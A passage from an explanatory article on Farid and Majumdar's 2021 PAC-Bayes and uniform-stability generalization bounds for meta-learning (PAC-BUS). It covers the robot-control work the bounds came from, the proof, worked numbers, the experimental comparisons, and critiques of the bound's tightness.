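# Farid and Majumdar's generalization bounds for meta-learning from PAC-Bayes and uniform stability

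## From guarantees for robots to guarantees for learners that adapt

*Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* is a 2021 paper by Alec Farid and Anirudha Majumdar of Princeton University. It concerns meta-learning, which uses data from many tasks to prepare a learner to pick up a new, related task from little data. Farid and Majumdar prove an upper limit on the learner's average error on new tasks, and they give an algorithm, PAC-BUS, that trains the learner by reducing that limit. They first posted the paper in February under the title *PAC-BUS*, had retitled it by October, and published it that year at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

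Farid and Majumdar worked in mechanical and aerospace engineering and came to the problem from robotics. Majumdar's laboratory wanted to know in advance how often a robot would succeed in places it had not seen. The 2021 theorem reuses the mathematics of that earlier work. *CAREER* (Majumdar, 2022), a set of slides for the US National Science Foundation, still listed the paper among the results of a project on guarantees for robot control.

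### Bounds, priors and posteriors

A model that does well on its training data may have found a general pattern or may have fitted the accidents of one sample, and you can't tell which from the training error alone. A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on the model's expected loss on unseen data. Researchers compute it from the training data, and it holds with a stated probability, such as 99%, over the random draw of that data. Loss here measures error from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). If the loss counts mistakes, a bound of 0.2 means the model makes at most one mistake in five on average. Theorists call a bound of 1 or more vacuous because it gives no information, since the loss can never exceed 1.

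Vacuous bounds are common. Pierre Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives the example of a neural network with 100 units, for which a basic bound is vacuous even with a million training examples. According to Alquier, this changed in 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous, though not yet tight, bounds for practical networks. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that many standard bounds on the weights of modern deep networks are still vacuous.

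Like Dziugaite and Roy, Farid and Majumdar use PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theory applies to a learner that outputs a probability distribution over parameter settings instead of one setting. To use the result, one draws a setting at random from that distribution. The learner's designer fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the data used to compute the bound. After seeing the data, the designer or the training algorithm picks another, the posterior. These terms come from Bayesian statistics, but the posterior need not follow from the prior by Bayes' rule. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), which describes PAC-Bayes as a bridge between Bayesian and frequentist statistics, notes that the posterior can instead come from minimizing the bound itself. The bound remains valid even if the prior is badly chosen, though it will be weak.

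What the bound charges for is the distance the posterior has moved from the prior. The measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which for a posterior $P$ and a prior $P_0$ over a finite set of options is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{P_{0,i}}.$$

The divergence is zero when the prior and posterior are the same. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over 100 options, a posterior that spreads its weight evenly over ten of them has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3. A posterior that puts all its weight on one option has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6, the maximum in this case. The reason for the penalty is that a learner that can move far from its prior in response to data can also fit chance patterns in that data.

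### A guarantee for a robot's policy

Majumdar and Goldstein (2018) applied this theory to robots in *PAC-Bayes Control*, presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in October 2018. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2019) added a grasping robot, a real drone and a version of the bound for changed conditions in a much longer paper with the same main title. It appeared in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in October 2020.

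Their main technique is to reduce the problem of guaranteeing a robot's performance to one that theorists have already solved for supervised learning. In ordinary supervised learning, a hypothesis takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, which a loss function scores. For the robot, the input is a whole environment, such as an obstacle course, a pattern of wind gusts, or an object on a table. The hypothesis is the control policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into commands. Running the policy in the environment for a fixed time produces a trajectory, which corresponds to the label, and the trajectory's cost, between 0 and 1, corresponds to the loss. For obstacle avoidance, the cost can simply be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

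With the dictionary in place the proof takes one line, because an existing PAC-Bayes bound for supervised learning simply changes its vocabulary. Let $N$ be the number of training environments, $C_S(P)$ the average cost on them of policies drawn from the posterior $P$, and $C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ the true expected cost over all environments of the kind. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training environments,

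$$C_{\mathcal D}(P)\;\le\;C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta}}{2N}}.$$

The inequality holds for every posterior at once, so the designer may choose $P$ after looking at the data. With 1,000 environments and $\delta=0.01$, the square-root penalty is about 0.066 if the posterior equals the prior and about 0.17 at a divergence of 50. At a divergence of roughly 2,000, the penalty reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous however well the robot did in training.

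Majumdar and colleagues train by minimizing the right-hand side of the bound, which weighs success in the training environments against distance from the prior. They calculate the final reported bound from a somewhat tighter form of the same theorem, which has no such simple formula. They assume that the training and new environments are drawn independently from one distribution, which they don't need to know, and that they can compute a policy's cost in each training environment, normally by simulation. They place almost no restriction on the robot's dynamics or sensors. This made the approach attractive because earlier guarantees had relied on strong assumptions about the geometry of the surroundings, such as wide gaps between obstacles.

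The drone was a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram hybrid of quadrotor and fixed-wing aircraft, which flew at two metres per second past large cylinders in a netted area. It had no obstacle sensor of its own. A motion-capture system located the cylinders, and a computer on the ground worked out what a depth sensor on board would have measured. After training on 1,000 simulated environments, the authors could guarantee an expected success rate of 88.6%, with 99% probability. In the real flights the drone got through 18 of 20 courses. (Princeton Engineering's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory* gives the guarantee as 88.4%.)

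Twenty flights are too few to establish such close agreement, since a drone with a true success rate of only 75% would succeed on 18 or more about one time in eleven. The real courses also did not come from the simulator, so the flights tested the model of the drone as much as the theorem. The guarantee was so high because the choice was among just 100 policies. If the prior was uniform, as in the authors' simulated ground-vehicle example, the divergence was at most 4.6 and the penalty at most about eight percentage points.

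In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to lift objects from a table. Its policy included a neural network whose last layers the authors trained as a distribution over weights. Training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, again with 99% probability, and the arm succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty reached about 78% and had no guarantee, which suggests that the penalty also reduced overfitting. The guarantee was conservative by about eleven points, and the authors thought that part of this gap came from estimating the training cost with too few random draws of the network.

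More data narrows such gaps. In a June 2019 poster, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar report that the guaranteed success rate on a simulated obstacle-avoidance problem rose from 73.8% with 100 training environments to 86.2% with 1,000 and 90.4% with 10,000. The estimated true success rate stayed near 92% throughout, so the additional environments tightened the guarantee but barely improved the policy.

The assumption of a single distribution is the one most likely to fail outside a laboratory. Majumdar and colleagues therefore derived a version of the guarantee for test environments that differ from the training environments by a bounded amount, though the user has to know that bound. In one simulation, the average obstacle radius was 11 centimetres larger in the test environments. With 5,000 training environments, they could still guarantee 80.3% success, against an estimated true rate of 91.8%.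 Majumdar told Princeton Engineering that even a 95% guarantee "probably isn't good enough" for an unmanned aircraft in a real environment.

### Learners that change

In all these examples the robot does no learning once training is over. The designer chooses a posterior, draws a policy from it, and runs that policy unchanged in the new environment. Majumdar and colleagues call this zero-shot generalization, in contrast to the usual reinforcement learning setting, in which a policy improves through repeated trials in the environment where it will have to perform. The drone reacts to the cylinders in front of it, but its rule for reacting is the same on every course.

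In meta-learning, the learner does change, adapting to each new task. For example, a photo app might have to tell a new owner's two cats apart after seeing five labelled pictures of each. Ten pictures are far too few to train an image classifier from scratch, but a developer who has the albums of thousands of other households, each with its own pets, can prepare the app so that ten are enough, because telling one pair of cats apart has much in common with telling another pair apart. Each household's problem is a task with its own data distribution, and learning a task from a handful of examples is called few-shot learning. The base learner adapts to one household, from a starting point that the meta-learner chooses using all the households in the training data.

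In model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, the starting point is a set of initial parameters $\theta$. On each training task $t$ the base learner takes one or a few steps of gradient descent, that is, small changes to the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss $L_t$ on the task's examples. A single step of size $\alpha$ gives

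$$\theta'_t=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_t(\theta).$$

The meta-learner then computes the loss at the updated parameters $\theta'_t$ and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average of these losses over the training tasks. The initial parameters may do badly on every task, because the meta-learner only optimizes how well the model does after a few gradient steps. The method is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that gradient descent can train.

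A guarantee for such a learner has to account for two sources of error, because the learner adapts to only ten of the owner's pictures and was trained on only a sample of households. The robot theorem only has to cover the step from training environments to new ones, since a simulator gives the cost of a policy in each training environment directly. For a task, the corresponding figure is the adapted model's average loss over all the pictures the owner might take, which nobody knows. The developer can measure the loss on the ten pictures, but the base learner has just been fitted to them, and its loss on future pictures may be much higher. According to Farid and Majumdar, the meta-learning bounds that other researchers had proved were either extremely hard to compute or were vacuous or nearly vacuous, even in very simple settings, and the papers presenting them gave no numerical values.

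Majumdar and colleagues had already published their plan to take on this problem. In the closing section of the longer control paper, they report that they are working on including a PAC-Bayes bound in the quantity that MAML, or a similar method, minimizes. They hoped for robots that could provably learn new tasks from little data. Majumdar and Goldstein had raised the idea at the start of the project, writing in the June 2018 preprint of the conference paper that they "will investigate" the same combination. The 2019 poster lists it under current and future work.

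In the same closing section, Majumdar and colleagues also discuss algorithmic stability, the other half of the 2021 theorem. A learner is stable if its output changes little when someone replaces one of its training examples. PAC-Bayes guarantees apply to a policy drawn at random, but the designer of a safety-critical robot may want a guarantee for one definite policy, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that stability bounds might provide it. The 2018 preprint had mentioned stability less specifically, as one of several frameworks beyond PAC-Bayes to consider in future work. Neither text connects stability with meta-learning. Farid and Majumdar made that connection in 2021, when they kept PAC-Bayes for generalizing to new tasks and used stability for generalizing to new data within a task.

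## How the bound is built and what it says

The pet-photo app's training loss is usually lower than its expected loss on new pictures from new households. In *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020) write this difference exactly as the sum of an outer-task gap, which comes from seeing only some of the tasks, and an inner-task gap, which comes from seeing only some of the data in each task. A proof can therefore bound the two gaps separately and add the bounds.

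### Earlier bounds on the two gaps

Several earlier proofs applied the same theory to both gaps. Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, used stability twice. The base learner is stable if deleting one of its examples changes the loss on any data point by at most $\beta$. The meta-learner is stable if deleting one training task changes the loss by at most $\beta'$. With $l$ training tasks and losses between 0 and 1, Maurer's bound adds to the measured loss

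$$2\beta'+(4l\beta'+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2l}}+2\beta.$$

Because $l$ multiplies $\beta'$ in the middle term, that term goes to zero as the number of tasks grows only if $\beta'$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt l$. Maurer showed this for a method based on regularized least-squares regression. Farid and Majumdar consider this requirement strong and hard for a meta-learner to meet.

Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, used PAC-Bayes twice. Their base learner outputs a posterior for each task, and their meta-learner searches for a good prior for it to start from. The meta-learner must also output a distribution, in this case over priors, which according to Farid and Majumdar can make training slow and the bound extremely hard to compute. The proof also needs a separate PAC-Bayes bound for every training task. To make all of these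 hold at once, Amit and Meir use a union bound, which adds up the probabilities that the individual bounds fail. For 1,000 tasks and an overall failure probability of 1%, each task's bound may fail with a probability of only 0.000005.

That loosens the bound substantially when examples are scarce. With ten examples per task, the within-task penalty in Amit and Meir's theorem is about 0.90 even if every distribution still equals its prior, so the bound is nearly vacuous. The union bound accounts for only part of this penalty. For a single task with ten examples, the PAC-Bayes theorem that Amit and Meir build on has a penalty of 0.62 at zero divergence, because ten examples can support only a weak guarantee at 99% confidence.

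Farid and Majumdar chose a different theory for each gap. They argue that going from known households to new ones resembles ordinary supervised learning, where PAC-Bayes had produced strong guarantees for neural networks. Within a task, they use stability, because a base learner in the style of MAML takes only a few gradient steps. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) had proved in *Train faster, generalize better* that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random part of the data, is stable when it takes few steps and so leaves little room for overfitting.

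### Uniform stability

Let $S$ be a dataset of $m$ examples from one task, and let $S^i$ be the same dataset with the $i$-th example replaced by another. Write $A(\theta,S)$ for the parameters that the base learner reaches when it starts from $\theta$ and adapts to $S$, and $\ell(A(\theta,S),z)$ for their loss on a data point $z$. The base learner has uniform stability $\beta$ if

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}\,\bigl|\ell(A(\theta,S),z)-\ell(A(\theta,S^i),z)\bigr|\le\beta$$

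for every dataset, every replacement, every data point $z$ and every distribution $P$ over starting points. The symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for an average, here over starting points drawn from $P$. Because the definition covers every possible dataset, $\beta$ doesn't depend on how learnable the task is, and its value is the same for correct labels as for random ones.

A swap shows why a stable learner generalizes. Adapt the app to ten pictures and look at its loss on the third, which will tend to be low because the app has seen that picture. Now replace the third picture with a new one, adapt the app again from the same start, and look at the loss on the new picture. The two situations differ only in the names of the pictures, so the average loss is the same in both. But stability means that the originally adapted app, which never saw the new picture, can do at most $\beta$ worse on it than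 the re-adapted app. On average, then, the loss on unseen pictures exceeds the loss on the adaptation pictures by at most $\beta$. In symbols, with $\hat L(\cdot\,;S)$ for the average loss on the examples in $S$ and $L(\cdot\,;t)$ for the expected loss on new data from task $t$,

$$\mathbb E_{S}\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}\,L(A(\theta,S);t)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{S}\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}\,\hat L(A(\theta,S);S)+\beta.$$

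This inequality holds on average over datasets and contains no $\delta$. Because it requires no confidence statement for any single household, Farid and Majumdar avoid the penalty that makes a PAC-Bayes bound so weak with ten examples.

To put a number on $\beta$, they take formulas from Hardt and colleagues. For a convex and sufficiently smooth loss, $T$ steps of gradient descent with a small enough step size $a$ give

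$$\beta\le\frac{2c^2Ta}{m}.$$

Here $c$ is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance in parameter space. The formula comes from comparing two runs of gradient descent that start at the same point but use datasets differing in one example. Each step averages the gradients of $m$ examples, so the differing example can add at most $2ac/m$ to the distance between the runs. Convexity ensures that the shared examples don't increase that distance. After $T$ steps the runs are at most $2acT/m$ apart, and multiplying by $c$ bounds the difference in loss. A more complicated formula covers non-convex losses, such as those of most neural networks, but it requires step sizes that shrink over time and does not apply to gradient descent on the full dataset.

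### The proof in three steps

The first step reuses the robot theorem, in which Majumdar and colleagues treated a whole environment as one data point. Farid and Majumdar treat the whole dataset of a task as one data point, and they replace the cost of running a policy with the loss after adaptation. The PAC-Bayes theorem still applies when computing that loss involves several steps of gradient descent, because it requires only independent samples and a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the sample and the parameters.

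| | Robot theorem | Meta-learning theorem |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | An environment | A task's dataset of $m$ examples |
| Number of samples | $N$ | $l$ |
| The posterior is a distribution over | Control policies | Starting points for adaptation |
| Score for one sample | Cost of running the policy | Loss on the $m$ examples after adapting to them |
| Term for new data within a sample | None | $\beta$ |

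Maurer had made the same substitution in a 2005 paper, which includes a table pairing each object of ordinary learning with its counterpart in meta-learning. Maurer proposed reusing established bounds at the task level, and the first step of the 2021 proof does this with a PAC-Bayes bound. This step gives an upper limit on the loss for new households, but only on the pictures the app adapts to.

The second step applies the stability inequality to each task and averages over tasks. Since $\beta$ is the same for all of them, it passes through the average unchanged. In the third step, the limit from step one replaces the first term on the right of the stability inequality. The result is Theorem 3 of the paper. With at least eight training tasks and losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, for all posteriors $P$ at once:

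$$\mathcal L(P)\;\le\;\frac1l\sum_{i=1}^{l}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}\,\hat L(A(\theta,S_i);S_i)\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt l}{\delta}}{2l}}\;+\;\beta.$$

The left side, $\mathcal L(P)$, is the expected loss on new data from a new task after adaptation, which is what the developer wants to know. Everything on the right side can be computed, at least approximately. Apart from changes in terminology, the only addition to the robot theorem is $\beta$.

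Many developers have more than ten pictures for each household in the training data, even though a new owner will supply only ten. Farid and Majumdar therefore give a second version of the theorem, in which the base learner still adapts to $m$ examples but the developer measures the loss on those and $n$ validation examples together. On average, the validation examples have the same loss as new data. The combined figure can thus be too low only because of the adaptation examples, which make up a fraction $m/(m+n)$ of the total, and the last term of the bound shrinks from $\beta$ to

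$$\frac{m}{m+n}\,\beta.$$

The base learner must not adapt to the extra examples. *Bridging the Gap Between Practice and PAC-Bayes Theory in Few-Shot Meta-Learning* (2021) shows why in a PAC-Bayes setting. A base learner that adapts to more data in training than it will have on the target task is stronger in training than it will be on that task, so the bound needs an additional penalty. The penalty disappears if the base learner adapts to a subsample that is the same size as the target task's data.

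### A worked example

Suppose the developer has 1,000 households, sets $\delta=0.01$, and obtains a posterior whose divergence from the prior is 50. The PAC-Bayes term is then 0.171, the same as for a robot with 1,000 training environments. With 10,000 households it would be 0.055. If the divergence were 5,000, which is plausible for a network with many weights, the term with 1,000 households would be a vacuous 1.58, and reducing it to 0.171 would take about 85,000 households.

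For the stability term, suppose the loss is convex with $c=1$ and the base learner takes five steps of size 0.1 on ten pictures. Then $\beta$ is at most 0.1. If each household in the training data has another 250 pictures for validation, the contribution of $\beta$ falls to 0.004. The whole bound improves by less than this, because its first term, the measured loss, goes up. If the average loss is 0.10 on the adaptation pictures and 0.18 on the validation pictures, the measured loss rises from 0.10 to 0.177. With 1,000 households and a divergence of 50, the bound then falls only from 0.371 to 0.352.

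Adding households reduces only the PAC-Bayes term. Without validation pictures, $\beta$ stays at 0.1 even with a million households, and to lower it the developer would need more adaptation pictures, fewer steps or smaller steps. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) describes this as typical of proofs that treat the two gaps separately, so the bound shrinks only as fast as the slower of its two parts. Newer bounds that treat both gaps together shrink as the product of the number of tasks and the number of examples per task grows, so more tasks help make up for having few examples in each.

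Farid and Majumdar describe their bound as tighter when the base learner "adapts quickly", which is the goal of meta-learning. In the formula, though, quick adaptation means few and small steps, and $\beta$ does not depend on how much those steps improve the model. A base learner that takes no steps is perfectly stable, with $\beta=0$, but it learns nothing about the new owner's cats. A low bound therefore requires a starting point from which a few small steps lead to a low loss, because only then are the first and last terms both small. If the same base learner took 50 steps, or took five steps on a single picture, $\beta$ would be 1.

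The guarantee also averages over households, over the ten pictures each might supply, and over starting points drawn at random from the posterior. An average loss below 0.352 is compatible with complete failure in one household out of three. The 99% is the probability that the bound holds over the random draw of training data, not the chance that the app will work for a particular owner. Theorem 3 also requires new households to come from the same distribution as the old ones, although Majumdar and colleagues had proved a separate theorem for robots in shifted environments. Ozdaglar and co-authors (2021) study MAML on an unseen task without assuming a shared distribution, and their upper bound on its error grows with the statistical distance between the new task's data and the training tasks' data.

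### Validation data without stability

With validation data available, there is a shorter way to a guarantee. The argument is not Farid and Majumdar's, although it uses only their definitions and the PAC-Bayes theorem from which they start. In step one of the proof, let the score for a household be the loss on its validation pictures $V_i$ alone, after the base learner has adapted to the ten others. This score also lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the starting point and the household's data, so the PAC-Bayes theorem applies and gives

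$$\mathcal L(P)\;\le\;\frac1l\sum_{i=1}^{l}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}\,\hat L(A(\theta,S_i);V_i)\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt l}{\delta}}{2l}}.$$

The left side is already the number the developer wants, because the base learner has not seen the validation pictures and the loss on them is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on everything the household might photograph. The inner-task gap is zero on average, so the proof does not need its second and third steps. $\beta$ drops out, along with its conditions on smoothness, the Lipschitz constant, and the number and size of the base learner's steps. One validation picture per household is enough for the proof.

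Farid and Majumdar rely on the same property of validation data when they derive their own second version. They write that their approach has to include the adaptation examples in the measured loss to obtain a guarantee for few-shot learning. That is true of a proof that goes through stability, but a guarantee for few-shot learning doesn't require such a proof. Nor does the detour make the bound tighter on average. For the same posterior, their second version exceeds the inequality above by

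$$\frac{m}{m+n}\Bigl(\beta-\bigl(\text{validation loss}-\text{adaptation loss}\bigr)\Bigr),$$

and for any posterior fixed in advance, the stability inequality itself implies that the average of this quantity is never negative. In the worked example, the bound from validation data alone is 0.351, against 0.352. With 250 validation pictures the difference is negligible, but it grows if there are few of them or if $\beta$ is a very cautious estimate.

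Chen and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the inner-task gap in 2020 by another route. They analysed the usual way of training MAML and similar methods, in which the base learner adapts to a "support" set and the meta-learner is trained only on the loss on a separate "query" set. Their bound equals Maurer's expression without its last term. The remaining gap depends on the number of tasks and the stability of the meta-learner, not on the number of examples per task. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Modern Meta Learning Algorithms*, Guan, Liu and Lu (2022) attribute this to the query set, which makes a bound for new tasks formally the same as a bound for new data in ordinary learning, so existing theorems apply directly. Replacing stability with PAC-Bayes at the task level then gives the inequality above.

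Using PAC-Bayes at that level does have an advantage over the 2020 result, because a PAC-Bayes bound over tasks doesn't require the loss to be smooth or Lipschitz continuous. Chen and colleagues assume both conditions to show that the meta-learner is stable, which their bound requires. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (2020), one reviewer objected that the assumption fails for networks with ReLU units, which are very common and include those in the paper's own experiments.

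Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) kept a within-task term in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* even though they had validation data. They bounded both gaps with PAC-Bayes and combined the results with a union bound, and part of their penalty shrinks only with the number of validation examples per task. For 1,000 tasks, ten validation examples per task and $\delta=0.01$, the penalty is 0.96 even at zero divergence. With 250 validation examples per task and a divergence of 50, it is 0.55, compared with 0.171 for PAC-Bayes over tasks alone. Part of Theorem 3's advantage over this bound therefore comes from avoiding a second PAC-Bayes term, and a proof can avoid that term without using stability.

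*Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory* (2020) objects that a bound like that of Chen and colleagues has little practical use because it doesn't show what else to change when a developer cannot get more tasks. Adapting to more pictures will usually lower an app's validation loss, but the bound only certifies that loss and does not predict it. The formula for $\beta$ is more informative because it shows how the guarantee varies with the number of examples and the number and size of the steps.

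The developer still needs stability if every household in the training data has exactly ten pictures and the guarantee must cover an app that adapts to all ten. The developer could instead hold back one picture per household and get a guarantee without $\beta$ for an app that adapts to nine.

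## The algorithm and its three tests

Theorem 3 holds for every posterior at once, so a developer can search for the posterior with the lowest bound. In *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, the algorithm PAC-BUS does this by gradient descent. The prior and the posterior are both Gaussian distributions over the network's initial weights, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $s_j$ for each weight $j$. Each round of training goes as follows:

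1. Draw one set of initial weights from the posterior.
2. Starting from those weights, run the base learner on each training task and record its loss.
3. Add the PAC-Bayes penalty and $\beta$ to the average loss, and move the posterior's means and variances a small step down the gradient of the total.

A single draw gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average loss over the posterior. Since a draw from a Gaussian is its mean plus random noise scaled by its standard deviation, the gradient shows how to change both. It has to pass through the base learner's own gradient steps, which calls for second derivatives of the loss, although Farid and Majumdar note that cheaper first-order approximations often do about as well. The divergence in the penalty has a simple formula for Gaussians:

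$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\frac12\sum_j\left[\frac{(\mu_j-\mu_{0,j})^2}{s_{0,j}}+\frac{s_j}{s_{0,j}}-1-\ln\frac{s_j}{s_{0,j}}\right].$$

In the published algorithm, $\beta$ is a fixed number that adds the same amount to the objective whatever the posterior is, so it doesn't affect the gradient. It matters earlier, when the developer decides how many steps the base learner takes. For the two tests that produce a guarantee, Farid and Majumdar chose the number of steps that gave the lowest bound, even where more steps might have lowered the loss.

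### From the training objective to a valid guarantee

The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right class. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Farid and Majumdar therefore keep the weights inside a ball, shrinking them back after any step that takes them outside it, so that the length of the network's output vector never exceeds a radius $r$. They then rescale the loss so that its lowest and highest values under this constraint become 0 and 1. The stability result still holds, because pulling two points back into a ball never moves them further apart.

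Farid and Majumdar train the prior on a separate set of tasks, because a prior chosen without data would be far from the posterior. They leave those tasks out when computing the bound, so it stays valid. They also give the rival methods the same extra data.

The last adjustment concerns the average over the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. After training, Farid and Majumdar draw many sets of initial weights, say $N$, and measure the average loss $\hat p$. With probability at least $1-\delta'$, the true average $q$ satisfies

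$$\hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\;\le\;\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{N},$$

and they put the largest such $q$ into the bound in place of $\hat p$. With 20,000 draws and $\delta'=0.01$, a measured loss of 0.200 becomes 0.209. The guarantee then holds with probability $1-\delta-\delta'$. Certifying a model in this way took far longer than training it: training took under an hour per method in the first two tests, and the final bound two to three days.

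### Points in a disc

In the first test, each task is to learn a hidden circle inside a disc of radius 1. The base learner is given ten points labelled as inside or outside the circle and has to classify new ones. The circle's centre and radius vary from task to task. Farid and Majumdar used 500 tasks for training the prior, 10,000 for training the posterior and computing the bound, and 1,000 for testing. Each training task also had 250 validation points. Because the boundary is curved, they used a neural network with a non-convex loss.

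Farid and Majumdar compared PAC-BUS with Amit and Meir's MLAP-M and with Yin and colleagues' MR-MAML. They used ordinary MAML, under the same constraint on its weights, as a baseline without a guarantee. The figures are averages over five runs with $\delta=0.01$.

| | Bound | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-BUS | 0.221 | 0.166 |
| MR-MAML | 0.342 | 0.158 |
| MLAP-M | 1.054 | 0.165 |
| MAML | none | 0.170 |

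The four methods perform about equally well, but PAC-BUS has by far the strongest guarantee. MLAP-M's bound is vacuous. The method cannot use the validation points, so its bound is computed from ten examples per task. The reported value also omits the sampling correction, which would have taken too long to compute.

The appendix repeats this test for seven step sizes and for one, three and ten steps of the base learner, without the sampling correction. Four of the results for PAC-BUS show what a guarantee can cost:

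| Base learner | Bound | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of size 1 | 0.169 | 0.127 |
| 3 steps of size 3 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| 10 steps of size 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.130 |
| 10 steps of size 3 | 1.650 | 0.115 |

The learner with the lowest bound takes a single step. Ten steps of size 3 reduce the test loss by about a tenth but make the bound vacuous. This conflict between test loss and bound is sharper for MLAP-M. With ten steps of size 3, it had the lowest test loss in the comparison, 0.045, but a bound of 10.1. The bound in the first row is also lower than the 0.221 that Farid and Majumdar report as their main result, which they obtained with one step of size 0.05. A correction of up to 5% would still leave it below 0.18. MR-MAML's best bound in the grid is 0.292, so PAC-BUS still has the lower bound when both methods use their best settings.

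Farid and Majumdar attribute the rise in the bound to $\beta$, which they say depends on both the number and the size of the steps. In their figures, only the number matters when there are few steps. With one step, the bound exceeds the test loss by 0.040 to 0.045 at every step size from 0.01 to 10. The excess is about 0.08 with three steps and about 0.22 with ten small steps.

Much of that excess is avoidable. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one example cannot change it by more than 1, so $\beta$ cannot exceed 1. With ten adaptation points and 250 validation points, the bound multiplies $\beta$ by 10/260, so the stability term never needs to exceed 0.038. The excess of 0.22 implies that the formula returned a $\beta$ of about 5. Replacing that with 1 would cut the bound for ten steps of size 0.1 from 0.350 to about 0.19. The bound from validation data alone, which has no $\beta$,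 would be lower still, at about 0.15.

The jump to 1.65 probably has another cause. MR-MAML's bound contains no stability term, yet it also jumps, from 0.303 to at least 4.75, once the learner takes ten steps of size 0.3 or more. Both bounds include the divergence between posterior and prior, so the posterior had most likely moved far from the prior in these runs.

### Sentences from Wikipedia

The second test, Mini-Wiki, comes from Mikhail Khodak and colleagues. A task consists of four Wikipedia articles, and the learner must identify which article a sentence comes from after seeing one, three or five example sentences ("shots") from each. A standard word-embedding method turns each sentence into a list of 50 numbers, which Farid and Majumdar scale to length 1. The classifier is logistic regression with 200 weights. Its loss is convex, so the simple formula for $\beta$ applies.

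Farid and Majumdar trained the prior on 100 tasks and the posterior on 1,000, and tested on 200. In this test, they compared their algorithm with MR-MAML and FLI-Batch, a method by Khodak and colleagues with a guarantee for convex losses.

| | 1 shot | 3 shots | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-BUS bound | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| FLI-Batch bound | 0.664 | 0.637 | 0.634 |
| MR-MAML bound | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.728 |
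| PAC-BUS test loss | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.390 |
| MAML test loss | 0.392 | 0.387 | 0.388 |
| PAC-BUS accuracy | 59.9% | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| MAML accuracy | 60.2% | 68.3% | 71.9% |

PAC-BUS again has the lowest bounds and performs about as well as MAML. Oddly, its guarantee gets weaker as the learner gets more examples and classifies more sentences correctly. The reason lies in the stability term. More adaptation examples reduce $\beta$, but they also increase its weight in the bound, and the two effects cancel. For $T$ steps of size $a$, the term comes to

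$$\frac{m}{m+n}\cdot\frac{2c^2Ta}{m}=\frac{2c^2Ta}{m+n},$$

which hardly changes with $m$ when there are 250 validation examples. The steps, however, did change. Farid and Majumdar settled on two steps of size 2.5 for one shot, four of size 5 for three shots and five of size 5 for five shots. The product $Ta$ thus rises from 5 to 20 and then 25, and the term grows about fivefold.

None of these bounds is vacuous, but they are all weak. A classifier whose weights are all zero gives each article a probability of 25%, whatever the sentence. Its cross-entropy is $\ln 4$, which the paper's formula rescales to

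$$\frac{\ln 4-\ln(1+3e^{-r})}{\ln(1+3e^{r})-\ln(1+3e^{-r})}.$$

This is less than 0.5 for every positive $r$, because the product $(1+3e^{r})(1+3e^{-r})$ is always greater than 16. An untrained classifier that guesses blindly therefore always has a loss below 0.5, while PAC-BUS guarantees only 0.506 for three shots and 0.510 for five. The other methods' guarantees are weaker. The test results show that the trained classifiers are much better than guessing, but the bounds do not establish this.

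The guarantee also covers a narrower set of tasks than the test did. The 1,000 tasks used four articles each, drawn from only 625 articles, so the same articles recur in many tasks. These tasks can be independent draws from the combinations of those 625 articles, but not from Wikipedia as a whole. The theorem then applies to new combinations of the same articles, whereas the test used 126 articles that the learner had never seen.

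### An error in the Lipschitz constant

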